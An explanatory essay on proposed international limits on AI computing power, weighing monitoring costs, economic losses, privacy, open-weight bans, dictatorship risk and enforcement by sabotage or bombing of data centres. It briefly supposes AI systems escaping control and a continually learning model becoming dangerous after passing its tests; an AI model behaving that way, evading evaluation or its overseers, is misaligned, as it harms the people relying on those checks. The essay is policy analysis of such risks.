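These estimates assume that the equipment works and does not delay construction. In the same study's financial model (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), opening a year late costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. An agreement signed before the tools were ready could cost even more, because inspectors might have to keep chips switched off. If a chip is useful for five years, leaving it off for a year wastes a fifth of its value, which is twenty times the top of Plan A's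 range.

The number of inspectors depends on the size of the smallest cluster they must watch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. The table applies that ratio to a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, supposing that owners divided all of it into clusters of the given size:

| Chips in each cluster (H100-equivalents) | Number of clusters | Inspectors, at two per cluster |
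|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 16 | about 3 million | about 6 million |

The real numbers would be far lower, because most chips are in large sites. But small clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their draft would make owners move small clusters into large monitored sites, which avoids the need for millions of inspectors. This would shift much of the cost to universities and start-ups, which would have to use their own chips remotely.

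### The benefits that people would lose

The best figure for opponents of a limit comes from one of its supporters, Kokotajlo of the Plan A team, who thinks that automating the whole economy would be worth something like $40 trillion a year. If a limit delayed that by a year, the loss would be 4,000 times the highest estimate for a year's monitoring equipment. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI could have saved even 1 percent of them, a year's delay would also result in 600,000 deaths that could have been prevented.

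The answer changes completely when economists include the chance of human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who wants the best for everyone and discounts the future by 3 percent a year. Even if AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate, the planner should build it only if the chance that it immediately causes extinction is below 0.28 percent.

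The threshold is so low because, in the model, extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by nearly two-thirds, so even enormous wealth cannot make up for a small chance of losing everything. At a risk of about 1 percent, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, very roughly $8 trillion worldwide, to remove the danger. That is the value of removing it entirely, which a limit on computers cannot guarantee. Someone who thought extra wealth stayed more valuable as people got richer, or who expected AI to save many lives, would accept a higher risk.

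A cruder calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. World output is about $115 trillion a year, so $40 trillion is about a third of it. At a discount rate of 3 percent, all future output is worth about 33 times this year's, if output never grows. A year's delay is then worth its cost if it reduces the chance of extinction by

(1/3) ÷ 33 ≈ 0.01

or one percentage point. This leaves out economic growth and counts people as worth only what they produce, so nobody should take the exact figure seriously. It does show that the dispute is mainly about how much safer a year of delay would make the world. People who think the total risk is far below 1 percent cannot justify the delay this way, but those who think it is 20 percent need only a modest improvement.

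A badly timed delay might not make the world safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during a takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress. A one-month pause at the start would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 50 percent to about 56 percent, or to about 65 percent if companies moved their research chips to safety work. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff continues, and a pause that starts after about 16 months does more harm than good. By then people are already running dangerous models, and there is little risk left for new safety research to prevent.

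The loss also depends on how strict the limit is. Kokotajlo thinks today's models alone would, over about 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did. In the Plan A scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent around 2032, so people would hardly notice that anyone had slowed AI down. The MIRI draft would cost much more, even with its exemptions for medical and self-driving systems, because a new general-purpose model could use at most a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Restrictions on home computers would also affect games, video editing and scientific work unrelated to AGI.

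### Home computers

Alexander defends chip rules by arguing that governments already regulate many industries this closely without becoming tyrannies. He compares Plan A's rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them must register and accept inspections. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and drug companies keep developing new stimulants. Alexander, who is a psychiatrist, admits that the rules cause a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. But he doesn't think they have created a police state, and AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

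He accepts that Plan A's rules would move the chip industry from about average to roughly the top 5 percent of American industries in how strictly the government regulates them. Governments might also have to tax consumer hardware until manufacturers could redesign it so that it could not train AI.

The comparison with medicines works best for large data centres. Pharmacies record every sale of a controlled medicine to a patient, and a chip regime that covered individual buyers would need similar records. The MIRI draft already asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to a similar comparison with nuclear technology, because uranium enrichment is an industrial process that no household needs, whereas AI chips are improved versions of something billions of people own. Governments can control uranium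 without monitoring the people who use the electricity it generates.

Several readers worried that restrictions would cover their own computers. One had built a home computer from old server parts and did not want a manufacturer or government deciding what it could run. This reader would accept rules only for hardware too powerful for an ordinary 120-volt socket. That socket supplies about 1,800 watts, enough for one H100 and its supporting equipment, so the MIRI limit of 16 H100s is well above the reader's threshold. But if the limit had to fall by two-thirds each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would be below one H100 after three years.

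Another reader said the rules might spread even without better algorithms. Manufacturers would design a chip that fell just outside the legal definition, and it would become the cheapest way to train AI. Officials would then widen the definition, and after a few rounds it would cover almost every computer. It would also be hard to build a consumer chip that could not train AI, because graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplication and addition.

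Defenders replied that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time. American food inspectors, for instance, allow an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. Specialised chips are also so much better at training that banning them would make training far more expensive, even if ordinary chips stayed legal. That is a good answer today, but it becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Food makers also have no financial reason to exceed the hair limit, whereas a chip just under the computing limit could be worth billions.

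### Private conversations and open models

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, raises the risk of government surveillance, a more serious worry than the loss of gaming computers. If most of the economy depends on AI, business plans, political strategies and private questions will all pass through monitored chips. A government with physical access to those chips could read nearly all of them.

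Plan A would let some consumers use AI without the company keeping a record. But it would firmly guarantee this on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee on 100 million. The limit for computing without either guarantee is 100 billion. At these limits, the firm guarantee would cover one-millionth of the total and the weaker one about a thousandth. The critique adds that these protections are easy to remove, because a country would face no penalty for abandoning its privacy promises, whereas it would risk losing its data centres if it abandoned the chip deal.

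Alexander answers that people have already lost much of this privacy. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI revealed that months earlier about a dozen employees had debated whether to report the killer's ChatGPT account to the police. Kokotajlo says that Plan A could work with much more private computing, and argues that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete halt. Monitoring systems that give inspectors only hashes would also help protect privacy. But legal protection would still be necessary, because a government that controlled the sites could later install more intrusive systems.

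From about 2030, Plan A would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, though perhaps a small one. The best open models already cost more than $100 million to train, and if the price rises to $10 billion, companies may stop giving them away. Governments may ban them even without Plan A, since nobody can force safeguards onto a model that people run themselves. In 2026 the US government banned even Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable until the company added protections against hacking and terrorism.

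Companies would have to publish their training methods instead of releasing open weights, so that others with the same computing power could build similar models. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. This would protect people against a monopoly but do little for someone without a data centre, who can run a downloaded model but can't use the published methods to train one.

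### Emergency powers that last

The strongest objection to tight controls is that they might lead to a permanent dictatorship. Whoever controls the world's computing power could control most of its economy. Some critics think this danger is greater than the one the controls would prevent, especially while democracy is weakening in many countries. They add that lasting oppression could be worse than extinction.

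The MIRI draft has no end date, and relaxing its limits would require both the United States and China to agree, so an emergency measure might become permanent. Scher and colleagues intend the requirement for joint agreement to protect the deal from short-term pressure. But it would also let either government keep the restrictions in force indefinitely, for example because they held back its rivals or justified watching its own researchers. The other government could still leave, but only after giving up its large clusters.

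Supporters reply that AI will also concentrate power if nobody restricts it. Alexander expects the current race to end with one company, or the government that takes it over, collecting most of the income that now goes to workers. Plan A is meant to leave 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries with about equally good AI. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that power would stay spread out without restrictions. But governments would have to carry out the whole plan, and Alexander himself worries that a government might ban open models and never require companies to publish their methods. One critic of Plan A thinks this is likely, because for every plan that protects the public, there is a very similar plan without the protections that the governments and companies in charge would prefer.

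The danger depends on how low the limit is set as well as on who is in charge. Inspecting a few hundred data centres would give officials power over some very large companies, which can hire lawyers and lobbyists. Inspecting small clusters, questioning researchers and controlling home computers would give them power over people who are less able to defend themselves.

### A country that refuses

A limit also needs some way to deal with governments that break it or never accept it. Under the MIRI draft, a country that another member suspects of cheating would first have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. That is fast for diplomacy, but in five days a cluster of 100,000 H100s could do 1.7 × 10^25 operations, seventeen times the legal limit for a training run.

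If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the council could order more monitoring, demand the surrender of chips or call for sanctions. Members could restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.

Members would also refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. A less noticed clause would stop unauthorised sales to those countries of *any* chip made with the 28-nanometre process, which manufacturers adopted over a decade ago, or a more advanced one. This would cover the main chips in practically every modern phone and laptop. It would give governments a strong reason to join, but much of the hardship would fall on the people of countries that stayed out, including those who had no say in their country's AI policy.

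As a last resort, members could sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to state this explicitly, because a clear threat is more likely to deter cheating. Countries that had never signed would face the same threat, which is what critics mean by global policing.

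The draft is least convincing when the offender is the United States or China, because either could veto a ruling against itself. The other could still attack on its own authority if it had credible evidence, and the council would review the attack only afterwards, subject to the same vetoes. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most would therefore depend on each one's own intelligence, judgement and armed forces.

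### Whether enforcement could start a war

Attacking another country's data centres could start a war. Scher and colleagues cite the campaigns against Iraq's and Iran's weapons programmes as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Those campaigns also had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer virus, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. *A system overview* cites the confident but mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger of escalating over ambiguous signs. A mismatch in a data centre's records could be just as ambiguous.

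*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best reply, which is that an uncontrolled race could lead to the same attacks. A country that sees its rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate the world. Either fear could justify sabotage, with or without a treaty.

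Hendrycks and colleagues expect this threat to deter countries from trying to win the race, much as nuclear weapons deter countries from attacking each other. They describe a ladder of responses:

1. spying on the rival's AI developers
2. secretly stealing weights or spoiling training runs
3. openly attacking data centres or their power supply with hackers
4. bombing data centres or power plants
5. attacking many sites, or threatening targets unrelated to AI

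They expect hacking to be enough in most cases. Burying a data centre to protect it from missiles would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The MIRI draft does not require this, because Scher and colleagues think countries could probably disable data centres without much harm to people nearby.

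Hendrycks and colleagues do not support a voluntary halt. They argue that armed forces want exactly the dangerous abilities that would trigger a halt, and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would soon collapse. Their approach would rely at first on the threat of force alone. Countries would then add inspections to avoid attacks on harmless data centres. MIRI's approach would start with limits and inspections and keep force in reserve.

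The argument that a race is equally dangerous is persuasive for giant projects, which would frighten rivals even without a treaty, but much weaker for small clusters. Without a treaty, no government would consider bombing a building because it held a few hundred chips. A treaty with a very low limit would make that building a possible military target, usually on poor evidence of a violation. The risk of war therefore probably grows as the limit falls, unless governments agree in advance to treat small violations as police matters.

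Force might be unnecessary if governments were frightened enough of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race or pause. It assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If both countries fear a catastrophe enough, both pause without any threats. The leading country may also pause alone if it is confident of winning anyway. But if each fears its rival more than it fears AI, both race, even if they expect the race to end in ruin. In that case a treaty would need credible threats, and it would be hardest to negotiate.

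### Who decides what to forbid

Plan A relies on threats more openly than the MIRI draft does, because each side could destroy the other's newest data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how the two countries could ruin each other's computing industries, but not how they would settle an ordinary disagreement first.

In the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American ones want to ban it, because a model that keeps learning might become dangerous after it has passed its tests. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. According to the critique, treaties exist to avoid settling disputes this way. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a formal procedure so that the outcome need not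 depend only on which country is stronger. The critique adds that the scenario's lack of a procedure is probably not an accident, since any rule that gave one side the deciding vote would be unacceptable to the other.

Without such rules, either country might also threaten destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain from an exchange in which both sides lost their data centres. An unstable leader might start one on impulse. False alarms and false accusations are also more likely than with missiles, because radar can detect a launch, while the sign that someone had begun building superintelligence might be a disagreement among experts.

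Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thinks open research combined with the mutual threat would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle each case as it arose. He may be right, but governments would have to accept the threat before they knew how those cases would turn out. According to the critique, this would probably make both governments hesitate, since they would certainly be giving their main rival power while the danger from AI is uncertain.
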